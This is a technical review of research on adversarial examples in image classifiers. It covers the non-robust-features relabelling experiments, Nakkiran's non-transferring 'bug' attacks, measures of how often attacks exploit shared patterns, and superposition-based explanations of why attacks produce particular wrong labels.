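Restricted ImageNet has no group for tigers or hyenas, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation. The dataset probably contains a few tigers anyway, because its cat group includes the "tiger cat" category, which has some tiger photographs mislabelled as tiger cats.

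If the fixed-rule experiment were run on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, every tiger might be relabelled "hyena" and every hyena "red fox". In the new network's training set, the label "hyena" would then appear only on pictures of tigers. If the result carried over, the network would still label clean photographs of hyenas correctly far more often than chance. It could have learned this only from the noise on the tigers, so that noise would have to contain patterns that people can't see but that predict hyenas in real photographs.

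"Hyena" would then be a wrong label for the tiger, but the image would contain some evidence for it. The accuracy figures do not show what the patterns are. The patterns could be fine details of fur, properties of the background or something nobody has named.

The figures are also averages over whole test sets, so they don't show that every altered tiger contains hyena patterns. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also have other causes.

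A bigger limitation for explaining which wrong label an image gets is that the experimenters chose every target. The comparison of similar and dissimilar targets showed that targeted PGD can reach almost any label. Hyena patterns in noise aimed at "hyena" therefore don't explain why an untargeted attack on a tiger photograph would end at "hyena" rather than "jaguar". Explaining that would require measuring how strongly the particular network responds to each set of patterns when they are added to that photograph.

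The results would be harder to interpret if the wrong labels came from an untargeted attack. Such attacks often change a model's label from one dog breed to another, and a picture of a Samoyed labelled "white terrier" teaches a network something about white terriers even without noise. One could estimate what the noise adds by training a control network on the unaltered photographs with the same wrong labels and subtracting its accuracy from the first network's.

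### Shared patterns and transfer

If different networks learn the same hidden patterns from similar photographs, noise made for one network should often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the fixed-rule images made with ResNet-50, then measuring their accuracy on clean photographs. When the same architectures were trained normally, ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the ones that had scored higher in this test.

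The same relationship appeared in a count of only the cases where the second network gave the attack's chosen label. This matters because most transfer rates count any wrong label. In the count of 289,244 examples, the second network's label rarely looked like a random target, but those networks had 1,000 possible labels.

The correlation is based on only five architectures and could have other explanations. For example, an architecture that resembles ResNet-50 in some unrelated way could both learn more from ResNet-50's noise and be more easily fooled by it. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that every wrong label is an accident of one network.

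### Images with the hidden patterns removed

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, a training set that contains mainly robust features. They took an adversarially trained network and recorded its internal responses g(x), just before the last layer, to each training photograph x. Then they took an unrelated photograph and altered it until it produced nearly the same responses:

minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

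The new image x_r received the label of x. Any pattern that the adversarially trained network ignores should still come from the unrelated photograph, so it should not predict the label. As a control, a second set of images was made in the same way with an ordinary network. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the network trained on each set labelled correctly, without an attack and with two attack budgets.

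| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Images from adversarially trained network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Images from ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing the images alone gave an ordinarily trained network some resistance to attack, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from the photographs, not just the training procedure. The control images mostly resemble the unrelated photographs they started from, so their labels look wrong, but here too a network trained on them learns the right classes. It scored 87.7 percent, well above the 63.3 percent in the relabelling experiment, perhaps because the changes to the control images had no size limit.

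The resistance is much weaker than adversarial training provides, and later tests were less favourable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt the robust images and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 4/255. Accuracy fell to 14.4 percent under PGD and 12.4 percent under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. Since the two figures are close, the choice of attack explains little of the drop. It probably matters more that these tests limited the changes to the image in a different way from the earlier ones.

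### Repetitions and disputes

The relabelling experiment has held up better. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues thank commenters for replicating and extending the results. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also reproduced both the random and the fixed-rule versions of the experiment on CIFAR-10.

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random version on five collections of small medical images. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 4/255 and weighted every class equally when measuring accuracy, which avoids the problem with the dogs in restricted ImageNet. The new network scored 59.2 percent on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, where guessing would score 11 percent. It scored 81.6 percent on PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes of chest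 X-ray, so guessing would score 50 percent. They did not use the fixed rule, so faint visible features may account for some of this accuracy.

Mouton and colleagues also tested the networks on images altered by blurring, compression, changes in contrast and other ordinary distortions. On these images, networks trained on the noise alone did only slightly better than chance, except on PneumoniaMNIST. On PathMNIST, the accuracy of a normally trained network fell from 88.6 to 24.9 percent, and that of an adversarially trained one from 76.1 to 45.8 percent. Non-robust features thus seem to help with images much like the training set and to fail on others. However, they tested only one kind of network on images of 32 by 32 pixels, and they note that real differences between hospitals might affect networks differently than artificial distortions do.

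A pattern that predicts hyenas may therefore do so only in photographs like ImageNet's, which would make it a real pattern in the data but not a property of hyenas. The result on CIFAR-10.1 shows that such patterns can still predict labels in new photographs, but those photographs came from a source very similar to the original.

Other recent studies use the distinction between robust and non-robust features to explain how training works. The theory in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) adds a feature that always lowers the training error on clean images but can raise it under attack. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) assumes that the hardest training images contain only non-robust and memorised features. In support, it reports that mislabelling the 5,000 hardest images barely changes how well an adversarially trained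 network resists attacks. Neither result helps much in predicting which wrong label an attack will produce.

Li and colleagues dispute that non-robust features are real features. They point out that even a meaningless pattern can predict a label if it appears consistently in the training images, and argue that a real feature should be useful whatever the training method. They compared training with labels to three methods that use none: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches and removing added noise. They trained networks on robust and non-robust images made from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, then fitted a simple classifier to the networks' internal responses.

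When networks were trained with labels, the non-robust images gave 65 percent of the accuracy that natural photographs gave. The figure was 7 percent with the matching method and 14 percent with noise removal. For the robust images, it was 88 percent with labels, 78 percent with matching and 86 percent with noise removal. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

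This is not a very fair test of whether the patterns are informative. Without labels, nothing in the training tasks connects the faint noise to a class, and a network trained to fill in missing patches will mostly learn about the visible picture. The low scores may only mean that networks need labels to find the patterns.

In tests of transfer, adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Networks trained on the same photographs can therefore be fooled by different hidden patterns. If several ordinary classifiers label the same altered photograph of a tiger "hyena", part of the reason may be that they all learned from the same labels.

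## Attacks that carry no trace of the wrong class

Some adversarial noise changes the label one network gives a photograph but has almost no effect on other networks, even ones with the same design and training photographs. If such noise changes a tiger's label to "hyena", the new label may have nothing to do with hyenas. The relabelling experiment showed that PGD noise contains patterns that predict the target class, but only on average over thousands of pictures, so an unknown share of the individual labels could still be accidents of one network's weights.

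### Noise that fools a single network

PGD noise aimed at a class tends to include real signs of that class. In Nakkiran's example, the noise pushes a dog photograph towards "plane". Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so the gradient may make the picture slightly bluer, which is weak but real evidence of a plane. He set out to remove such evidence from the noise and keep the rest.

He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more from different random starting weights. Each step of his attack lowers the sum

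L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y) over the ten other networks

where f is the attacked network, t the target and y the true class. Lowering the sum pulls f towards "plane" while holding the other ten at "dog".

A simplified case with two classes shows why this works. Suppose each network's preference for "plane" grows along two directions in pixel space, one that all the networks share and one of its own. At the start, the ten networks are confident in "dog", so their loss has almost no gradient and the picture moves in both the shared direction and f's own. Movement in the shared direction soon makes the ten networks less confident, so their gradient grows and pushes the picture back. They barely respond to movement in f's own direction, so that movement continues until f labels the picture "plane".

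Nakkiran then tried the altered images on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the attack.

| Attack | Limit on the change | Target label from the attacked network | Target label from a new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 per value | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's | 8/255 per value | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD | total length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's | total length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

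Noise within the same budget can therefore produce the same label while affecting only one network. The ten networks might have been the only others to ignore this noise, but the new network ignored it too.

He also repeated the fixed-rule version of the relabelling experiment, in which every altered cat photograph gets the label "deer". The next table shows the new network's accuracy on clean photographs, measured against both the correct labels and the shifted ones.

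| Attack | Limit on the change | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 per value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 8/255 per value | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD | total length 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | total length 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's noise, the network learned to recognise visible cats and label them "deer". Its accuracy of 2.5 percent is below the 10 percent expected from guessing because it was consistently wrong. Ilyas and colleagues had seen a similar result in their control, where the noise came from an adversarially trained network.

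Nakkiran's PGD figures are also lower than the original ones, which were 43.7 and 16.2 percent. He used larger budgets and 10 steps instead of 100, which may explain the difference. How much a new network can learn from the noise evidently depends on the method used to make it.

Engstrom and colleagues, replying for the original team, accepted the result. They wrote that they had meant to claim only that useful hidden patterns exist, so fixing bugs would not remove the whole weakness, and that they had never ruled out adversarial examples that are bugs. They also thought the result supported their view, because Nakkiran's noise neither transfers nor teaches a new network anything, and it fell on the trend line when they added it to their earlier comparison of those two properties. The two sides agree on the facts, but neither measured how often an ordinary attack produces an example that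 is only a bug.

### Black squares, white squares and wrong training labels

Nakkiran's second construction is a set of images that contains no useful but fragile patterns. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph and is either all black or all white, with slight random noise on every pixel. A tenth of the images have the wrong label. If black is −1 and white is +1, a classifier that adds up the pixels can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9 percent of the training labels, including wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel, about 1.3/255 of the brightness range, flipped the network's label on almost every test image.

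The network was still robust after one pass through the training images, but became vulnerable later, as it fitted the mislabelled squares. A white square labelled "black" differs from its correctly labelled neighbours only in the pixel noise, so a network that fits both labels has to change its prediction over a very small distance.

Whether these data lack non-robust features depends on the definition. Nakkiran rejects Ilyas and colleagues' definition because, for any robust feature, there is a non-robust function with the same values on all real images. Under that definition, even black and white squares have non-robust features. Engstrom and colleagues did not contest the example. They said it neatly demonstrated what theory had already predicted about overfitting, and noted that the network stays robust if the labels are clean.

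Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove a general version. Suppose that images fall into clusters of radius ρ, each containing a single class. With enough training images, nearly every cluster will contain at least one wrong label. A network that reproduces all the training labels must give the wrong answer at that image, and every other image in the cluster is within 2ρ of it. For 100 equally common clusters and 1 percent of wrong labels, their formula gives about 76,000 training images for 95 percent confidence that every cluster is vulnerable. (Real photographs of one class are usually much further apart than any attack budget, so the theorem may not explain much about ImageNet.)

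They also made 4,000 noisy copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, switched some of the labels and trained a network until it had memorised them all. When they then attacked the network and plotted its internal responses, most of the altered 0s lay close to 0s labelled "1" in training.

A single mislabelled training image can therefore cause a wrong label, without any visual similarity or hidden pattern. If ImageNet contained one tiger labelled "hyena" and a network had memorised it, adversarial noise might easily push similar tigers to "hyena". A second network trained on the same photographs could memorise the same bad label, so the error could appear in both networks and look like a shared feature.

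Memorised wrong labels are probably a minor cause in practice. Sanyal and colleagues found mislabelled images in both MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, but they say real classifiers are much more vulnerable than these labels alone would make them. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) adds that the labelling mistakes people make seem to do less damage than random ones.

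### How often ordinary attacks produce accidents

Jennifer Crawford and colleagues estimated in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* what share of the adversarial examples made by ordinary attacks are "bugs", which they define as examples that do not work by adding or removing patterns that predict a class in the data. To find bugs, they trained four more networks for each attacked network, with the same design and training procedure but different random starting weights, and averaged their outputs. If the noise barely changes this average, it probably relies on something peculiar to the attacked network.

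They measure the change with the Jensen-Shannon distance, JS, which compares two lists of probabilities by how far each is from their average. It is zero when the lists are identical. With f̃ for the averaged output of the four copies, the score of an altered image is

JS_Δ = JS( f̃(x), f̃(x_adv) ) / ρ

ρ is the average distance between the copies' outputs for a clean photograph of the true class and a clean photograph of the wrong class. Dividing by ρ corrects for the larger distances produced by networks that give more extreme probabilities. A score of 1 means that altering the tiger changed the four copies' outputs as much as replacing it with a real hyena would. A score near 0 indicates a bug.

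Suppose there are only two classes, and the copies typically give a clean photograph's true class a probability of 95 percent. If the noise raises their probability for "hyena" from 5 to 10 percent, the score is just under 0.10. If the noise raises it to 50 percent, the score is 0.54. (These scores take the distance to be the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the usual convention.) A cutoff of 0.10 therefore picks out noise that hardly affects the other networks.

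Crawford and colleagues used 100 steps of targeted PGD to attack a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give the share of successful attacks that scored below each cutoff.

| Budget | Accuracy under attack | Below 0.10 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 51.4% | 23.1% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 10.4% | 0.3% |
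| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

By the loosest cutoff, nearly two thirds of the successful attacks were bugs at the smallest budget, but almost none were at 8/255. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, the share below 0.10 fell from 34.7 percent at 3/255 to 1.2 percent at 16/255.

These are shares of the successful attacks, and few attacks succeed at 1/255. The network labelled 94.1 percent of clean photographs correctly. Out of every hundred photographs, the attack made it mislabel about 28 of these at 1/255 and about 90 at 3/255. By that rough count, the number of bugs per hundred photographs rose from about 18 at 1/255 to 36 at 3/255, then fell to about 14 and then practically zero as the budget grew further. PGD keeps altering a photograph after its label has changed, so one that yields a bug at 3/255 may well pick up shared patterns by 8/255.

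The panda's noise was smaller than one brightness step, which would put it in the first row. But an ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 one, and small changes add up over more values, so the shift from bugs to shared patterns may happen at a much smaller budget on ImageNet.

Attacks that look for the smallest possible change seem the most likely to produce bugs. DeepFool's confusion of brain coral with jackfruit seemed to reflect a shared surface pattern, but the noise behind it may work only on GoogLeNet. The label could still be informative, because noise that carries no trace of the wrong class takes a photograph across the nearest boundary, and the class on the other side may be the same in every network. JS_Δ tests whether the noise affects different networks in the same way, which is not quite the same as whether the label has the same cause in each.

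### Bugs in narrow places

Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around altered images. They found that bugs sit in narrow dips, where a slight random change to the image steeply raises the loss for the wrong label. The loss was about as smooth around images whose noise used shared patterns as it was around clean photographs.

This led them to test sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At 1/255, the share of bugs fell from 64.3 to 27.8 percent and the accuracy under attack rose from 66.5 to 79.1 percent. The smallest change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at about 3.3/255 on average, whereas adversarial training raised it to about 13/255. Sharpness-aware minimisation seems to remove bugs while leaving the network just as dependent on fragile patterns, which is fairly good evidence that the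 two weaknesses are separate.

Comparing networks at a single budget can mislead, though. At 8/255, bugs made up 36.6 percent of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network, against 0.2 percent for the ordinary one. Few attacks on the adversarially trained network worked at that budget, because exploiting its shared patterns mostly required a larger one. Bugs therefore made up more of its successful attacks, even though the network had not become more prone to them.

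Networks trained on the "robust" images of Ilyas and colleagues remain easy to attack, and bugs do not explain why. When Crawford and colleagues replicated the work, attacks at 8/255 cut one such network's accuracy to 2.0 percent, but only 9.6 percent of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. They conclude that the network had still learned non-robust features from images meant to exclude them.

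### Flipping, cropping and tilting the picture

Programmers usually flip, crop, tilt and recolour training photographs at random so that a network learns patterns that survive these changes. Noise that imitates those patterns should also survive the changes, whereas noise that depends on a narrow dip should not. Crawford and colleagues tested this with a noise budget of 16/255, applying the same random changes they had used in training.

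| Noise | Kept the target label | Returned to the true class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Nakkiran's method | 3.9% | 85.7% |

The remaining tenth of the non-transferring images got some third label. The gap is very large, and the test takes much less compute than training four more networks. But it compares two extremes, because ordinary PGD at 16/255 almost never produces bugs and the other images came from an attack that specifically avoids shared patterns. The comparison doesn't show whether the bugs that ordinary PGD finds at 1/255 also disappear when the picture is flipped. A picture that has only just crossed a boundary could return to its true class after any disturbance, whatever its noise contains.

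Earlier work had suggested the same. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) used attacks that averaged out the effect of random pixel noise to transfer better between models. The resulting images also stayed misclassified more often after rotation, blurring and JPEG compression, although the attacks had not been optimized for any of these changes.

The result of the test depends on which disturbance is used. Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed images that had been altered to get the least likely class, and most returned to the true class. That does not show that the alterations were bugs, because many of the patterns that predict a class in ImageNet may be fine detail that a camera blurs. Crawford and colleagues note that the result also depends on the strength of the disturbance, and that the test only makes sense for disturbances the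 network was trained on.

### Two networks, two wrong labels

A label that fails to transfer may still rest on real patterns. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) separately counted cases where a second network made the same mistake as the attacked one and cases where it gave a different wrong label. On three collections with ten classes each, most transferred mistakes were the same in both networks. Different mistakes still occurred even between networks that had the same design and starting weights and differed only in chance events during training, such as the order of the photographs. With one-step targeted attacks on one collection, different mistakes made up about 20 percent of cases. Larger budgets produced more shared mistakes but did not reduce the different ones.

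Their explanation is that the noise can contain patterns of two classes at once, and that the networks weigh these patterns differently. To test it, they altered each training photograph so that one network would assign it one random class and a second network would assign it another. On CIFAR-10 this worked for over 90 percent of the photographs. They then trained new networks on the altered images, using either the first network's wrong labels or the second's.

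When the two attacked networks were ResNet-18s with the same starting weights, the new networks classified 50 to 54 percent of clean photographs correctly after training on one set of labels and about 59 percent after training on the other. The noise must therefore have contained useful patterns for both classes. With another pair of attacked networks, one new network scored 10.2 percent, no better than guessing, but a network of a different design reached 71.0 percent on the same images and labels, so those images also contained patterns that a network could learn. Faint visible traces of the target may account for some of this accuracy, as in the original experiment with random targets.

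The experiment shows that an attacker can put both sets of patterns into one picture. It does not show that this is why two networks happen to disagree about an altered tiger, but it does rule out treating every disagreement as a bug.

It also exposes a gap in JS_Δ, which measures how much the copies' output changes but not which label they change to. Suppose the attacked network labels a tiger "hyena" while the four copies move from "tiger" to "jaguar". The score is high, so the image counts as one that uses patterns in the data. But those patterns may well be the jaguar's, and the "hyena" label could still be an accident. Studying the wrong label itself requires recording which label the copies give, as Waseda and colleagues did.

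Noise that has to fool several networks at once should contain fewer patterns that affect only one of them. Waseda and colleagues made targeted noise for 5,000 photographs using ResNet-18 alone. The noise fooled ResNet-18 on 4,586 photographs and also fooled VGG-16 on 676 of those, and the two networks gave the same wrong label on 63 percent of the 676. When the noise had to fool DenseNet-121 as well, it fooled ResNet-18 on only 3,012 photographs, but it also fooled VGG-16 on 1,058 of those, and the wrong labels matched on 80 percent of the 1,058. *Robust Transferable Feature Extractors* (2022) uses the same idea for defence. It trains a filter against noise that fools a group of networks, so that the filter concentrates on the weaknesses they share.

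### Testing the tiger's label

If one network labels one altered tiger photograph "hyena", that is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on hyena-like features, particularly if the noise budget was small. A better test would run several retrained copies of the network on the same altered photograph and count how many label it "hyena", not just how many are wrong. Some of the copies should be trained on different photographs, so that they cannot all memorise the same mislabelled image. The label should also stay the same when the altered photograph is flipped or cropped in the ways used during training.

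Even if every copy labels the image "hyena", the reason could be that hyena is the second most likely class for that tiger in all the networks, so the test also needs a comparison with random noise. If the copies disagree, the "hyena" label may be an accident or may come from patterns that the copies weigh differently, and only retraining on many such images could show which.

Most of the evidence for bugs comes from targeted attacks on small images with ten classes. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and feature-based examples to lie on a continuum, so any cutoff between them is somewhat arbitrary. They also warn that their measure may fail for designs whose performance varies a lot between training runs. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* reports that a chosen target label carries over to other networks far less often than an untargeted error does. Noise aimed at "hyena" could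 therefore often fail the retraining test even if it contained hyena patterns.

Untargeted attacks may be more likely to produce the same wrong label in different networks. Waseda and colleagues also attacked networks that distinguish 100 types of aircraft, many of them hard to tell apart. They found that untargeted noise often led the second network to the same wrong type as the first, whereas random errors would have agreed about 1 percent of the time. Aircraft types resemble each other much as wild cats do, so if an untargeted attack produces the label "jaguar", that label has a reasonable chance of recurring across retrained networks, though it is harder to predict whether "hyena" would recur.

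## Overlapping features inside the network

Several retrained copies of a network might all label an altered image of a tiger "hyena" even if the noise has little to do with hyenas. This can happen if the copies store their features in overlapping directions, because changing one feature then also changes the values the network computes for others.

Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in that space, and that a feature is stronger the further the point lies in its direction. A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are almost at right angles. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and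 one feature can cause a false reading of another. These false readings, called interference, usually do little harm, because a photograph contains only a few of the things a network can recognise and thresholds in the network suppress weak signals.

### Seven arrows on a sheet of paper

Seven arrows of length 1 point outward from the centre of a sheet of paper, evenly spaced around a circle. Clockwise, in an invented order, they represent tiger, hyena, teapot, school bus, yurt, coral and washing machine. The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.62 for neighbours, −0.22 for arrows two places apart and −0.90 for arrows three places apart. One unit of tiger in a picture therefore also adds 0.62 to the readings for hyena and washing machine, and subtracts 0.90 from those for school bus and yurt.

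Now take a picture with 1 unit of evidence for a tiger and 0.2 units for everything else. An attacker wants the label "hyena". Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derive the most efficient way to do this in a linear network. Each feature i, with direction vᵢ, should change by an amount

δᵢ ∝ vᵢ · (v_hyena − v_tiger)

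The table applies this formula to the seven arrows, with a change just large enough to switch the label.

| Class | Evidence before | Change | Evidence after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hyena | 0.20 | +0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Teapot | 0.20 | +0.10 | 0.30 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| School bus | 0.20 | +0.08 | 0.28 | −0.72 | −0.44 |
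| Yurt | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Coral | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.12 | −0.18 | −0.46 |
| Washing machine | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The network now labels the picture "hyena", although it contains almost four times as much tiger as hyena. The largest changes are a little more teapot and a little less washing machine. Adding a unit of hyena raises the hyena score by 1 but also raises the tiger score by 0.62. Adding a unit of teapot raises the hyena score by 0.62 and lowers the tiger score by 0.22, so it closes the gap between the two scores more than twice as fast.

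An attacker who changed only the tiger and hyena features would have to move each by 0.4. The picture would then contain equal amounts of both, so "hyena" would hardly be a mistake. The attack produces a clear mistake only because it uses the other features.

The order of the arrows also affects which labels an attack can reach easily. An attack from "tiger" towards "teapot" passes through the region where "hyena" has the highest score. Stevinson's team point out that a class between the original and the target can get the highest score before the target does.

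A two-dimensional example exaggerates the effect, because real layers have hundreds of dimensions and much smaller overlaps. Suppose the hyena direction overlaps with 1,000 other features by 0.05 each, which is about typical of random directions in 400 dimensions. The most efficient way to raise the hyena reading changes each of those features by a twentieth as much as the hyena feature. Together they add 1,000 × 0.05², or 2.5, to the reading for every 1 that the hyena feature adds directly. So about 71 percent of the rise comes from features unrelated to hyenas, though each changes only a little. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add that an attack can repeat this at every layer, because the false readings from one layer are the input to the next.

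### A task with a known right answer

Testing whether real attacks work this way requires knowing what the features are, and nobody knows that for a network trained on photographs. Stevinson and colleagues therefore invented a task. The input is a list of numbers, most of them zero, divided into one group per class. The correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network has to compress the whole list through a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than there are classes, then predict the correct class.

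This task let the researchers recalculate the true class after an attack, which is impossible with photographs. They counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed while the largest group stayed the same.

In one example with seven classes and two dimensions, PGD changed the network's answer from class 2 to class 6. The changes to the input follow the arrows, although they look arbitrary at first. The attack adds evidence for any class whose arrow points the way the attack moves the internal point, not just class 6, and removes evidence for classes whose arrows point the other way.

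The researchers then compared thousands of PGD attacks with the changes that their formula predicts. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random changes of the same size had a cosine similarity of about 0.

I find this match less impressive than it looks. In a linear network, the formula for the best change is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients, so a high cosine mostly confirms that PGD works as intended. The results of reducing the overlap are more informative.

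When the network had as many dimensions as classes, its directions were all at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change that switched the label had also changed the true class. In another test, the bottleneck stayed at two dimensions while the number of classes increased. At an attack budget of 0.1, robust accuracy was 100 percent with two classes, 88 percent with four, 75 percent with six and 56 percent with eight, while accuracy without an attack stayed above 99 percent. Because the bottleneck's size was fixed, the drop in robust accuracy was probably caused by crowding more classes into the same space.

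### Why two networks might share a layout

If every training run arranged the arrows in a different order, a wrong label that depends on the order would rarely recur from one run to the next. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether the training data determines the order, using three versions of the task. In the first, all features were independent. In the second, each feature always appeared together with a partner from another class. In the third, the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours often appeared together and distant classes rarely did.

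For each version they compared 25 pairs of networks with different random starting weights. They calculated the cosine between every two features in each network, then measured how well the two sets of cosines agreed. They also tried attacks made on one network of the pair on the other. These are the results for seven classes in two dimensions:

| Features in the training data | Similarity of the layouts | Attacks that transferred |
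|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.23 | 18% |
| In pairs | 0.47 | 32% |
| In a cycle | 0.88 | 94% |

The proposed explanation is that training places features that often occur together where they interfere least. Fewer layouts remain as the data impose more of these constraints. Pairing had a smaller effect in larger networks. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.17 for independent features, 0.25 for pairs and 0.80 for the cycle.

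They also prove that two networks whose arrows differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. In this simple setting, the scores depend only on the overlaps between arrows, which rotation leaves unchanged, so the two networks give identical scores to every input and make the same mistakes. The earlier step is more interesting: correlated data push separately trained networks towards the same layout. If that also happens with photographs, it would account for shared wrong labels as well as shared vulnerability, because networks with the same layout make the same mistakes.

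Overlapping features complicate the test from the previous section, which retrains a network several times and counts how many copies repeat the label "hyena". Agreement among the copies would rule out an accident of one network's weights, but the noise may still contain no hyena patterns. The features could overlap in the same way in every copy, so that teapot patterns raise the score for "hyena".

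### Ten classes squeezed into two dimensions

Stevinson and colleagues also tested a small vision transformer trained on photographs from CIFAR-10. After training, they froze the network and replaced its last layer with a bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions, followed by a layer that produced the ten scores. The two middle columns of numbers show how much of its normal accuracy each network kept under attack, and the last column shows the transfer rate between networks with different starting weights.

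| Dimensions | Accuracy without attack | Surviving at ε = 0.01 | Surviving at ε = 0.05 | Transfer at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 62% | 5% | 39% |
| 3 | 67% | 70% | 7% | 32% |
| 5 | 76% | 77% | 9% | 26% |
| 10 | 81% | 82% | 11% | 25% |

Tighter bottlenecks made the networks easier to attack and the attacks more likely to transfer, as in the invented task. But the network with ten dimensions can represent all ten classes at right angles to each other, and an attack with a budget of 0.05 still removed about nine tenths of its accuracy. Overlap between classes in the last layer can therefore explain only a small part of the weakness. The rest may come from overlapping features in earlier layers or from something else. The experiment can't show which, because it controls only the last layer.

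The attacks made for a bottlenecked network shifted the original network's scores in similar directions, without changing its label. So the bottleneck seems to have amplified an effect already present in the original network.

The layouts had a similar order in all the training runs and often grouped classes by meaning, with cat next to dog. This suggests that an attack on a cat should tend to produce "dog". But the researchers did not publish a count of which classes turned into which, so for photographs, their claim to explain class-specific weaknesses is based on the layout, not on the wrong labels.

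The two sets of experiments also partly conflict. In the invented task, features that occur together are placed where they interfere least, but in the vision transformer, similar classes are placed next to each other. Stevinson's team reply that the layout in the last layer depends on which classes are hard for the network to distinguish, and that it probably resembles the network's confusion matrix on ordinary images.

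They supported this with a larger transformer already trained on ImageNet and a collection of 14 million photographs. After further training on CIFAR-10, it made almost no mistakes, and the shared order disappeared. The ten classes were about equally far apart, in an order that varied randomly between runs. Networks thus seem to end up with the same layout when they confuse the same classes, but not when they confuse none.

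That makes the geometry less of an independent explanation for wrong labels than it first appears. If the layout follows ordinary confusions, then predicting "dog" for an attacked cat from the layout is much the same as predicting it from the runner-up on the clean photograph. In the drawing, too, the hyena was a joint runner-up before the attack because its arrow is next to the tiger's. (So was the washing machine, and an untargeted attack could have gone either way.)

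### Weakness without overlap

According to Stevinson and colleagues, superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but it is not necessary. Their counterexample is a network that adds two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. It learned to do this perfectly by turning each number into a set of sine and cosine waves. It stores these waves at right angles to each other, so they do not overlap.

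PGD could still fool the network. The input normally marks exactly one number, and the attack mixed in small amounts of the others in a pattern that matched the frequencies of the network's waves. With this understanding, the researchers could build attacks without using gradients. For the sum 0 + 0, such an attack needed a change of length 0.22, close to PGD's 0.17 and far below the 2.04 that simple noise required. None of the attacks transferred to networks that had learned other frequencies.

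This weakness, called algorithmic brittleness, is unusual because the wrong answer depends on the exact method a network has found for doing arithmetic. Training with guarantees against small changes raised accuracy under one attack from 0 to 85 percent, but larger attacks still succeeded in the same way. Image classifiers might contain similar mechanisms, and a wrong label from such a mechanism would be weak evidence about overlapping features.

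### Changing the overlap, then the robustness

Gorton and Lewis make the bolder claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They offer a theoretical argument and three experiments in which they change either superposition or robustness and measure the other.

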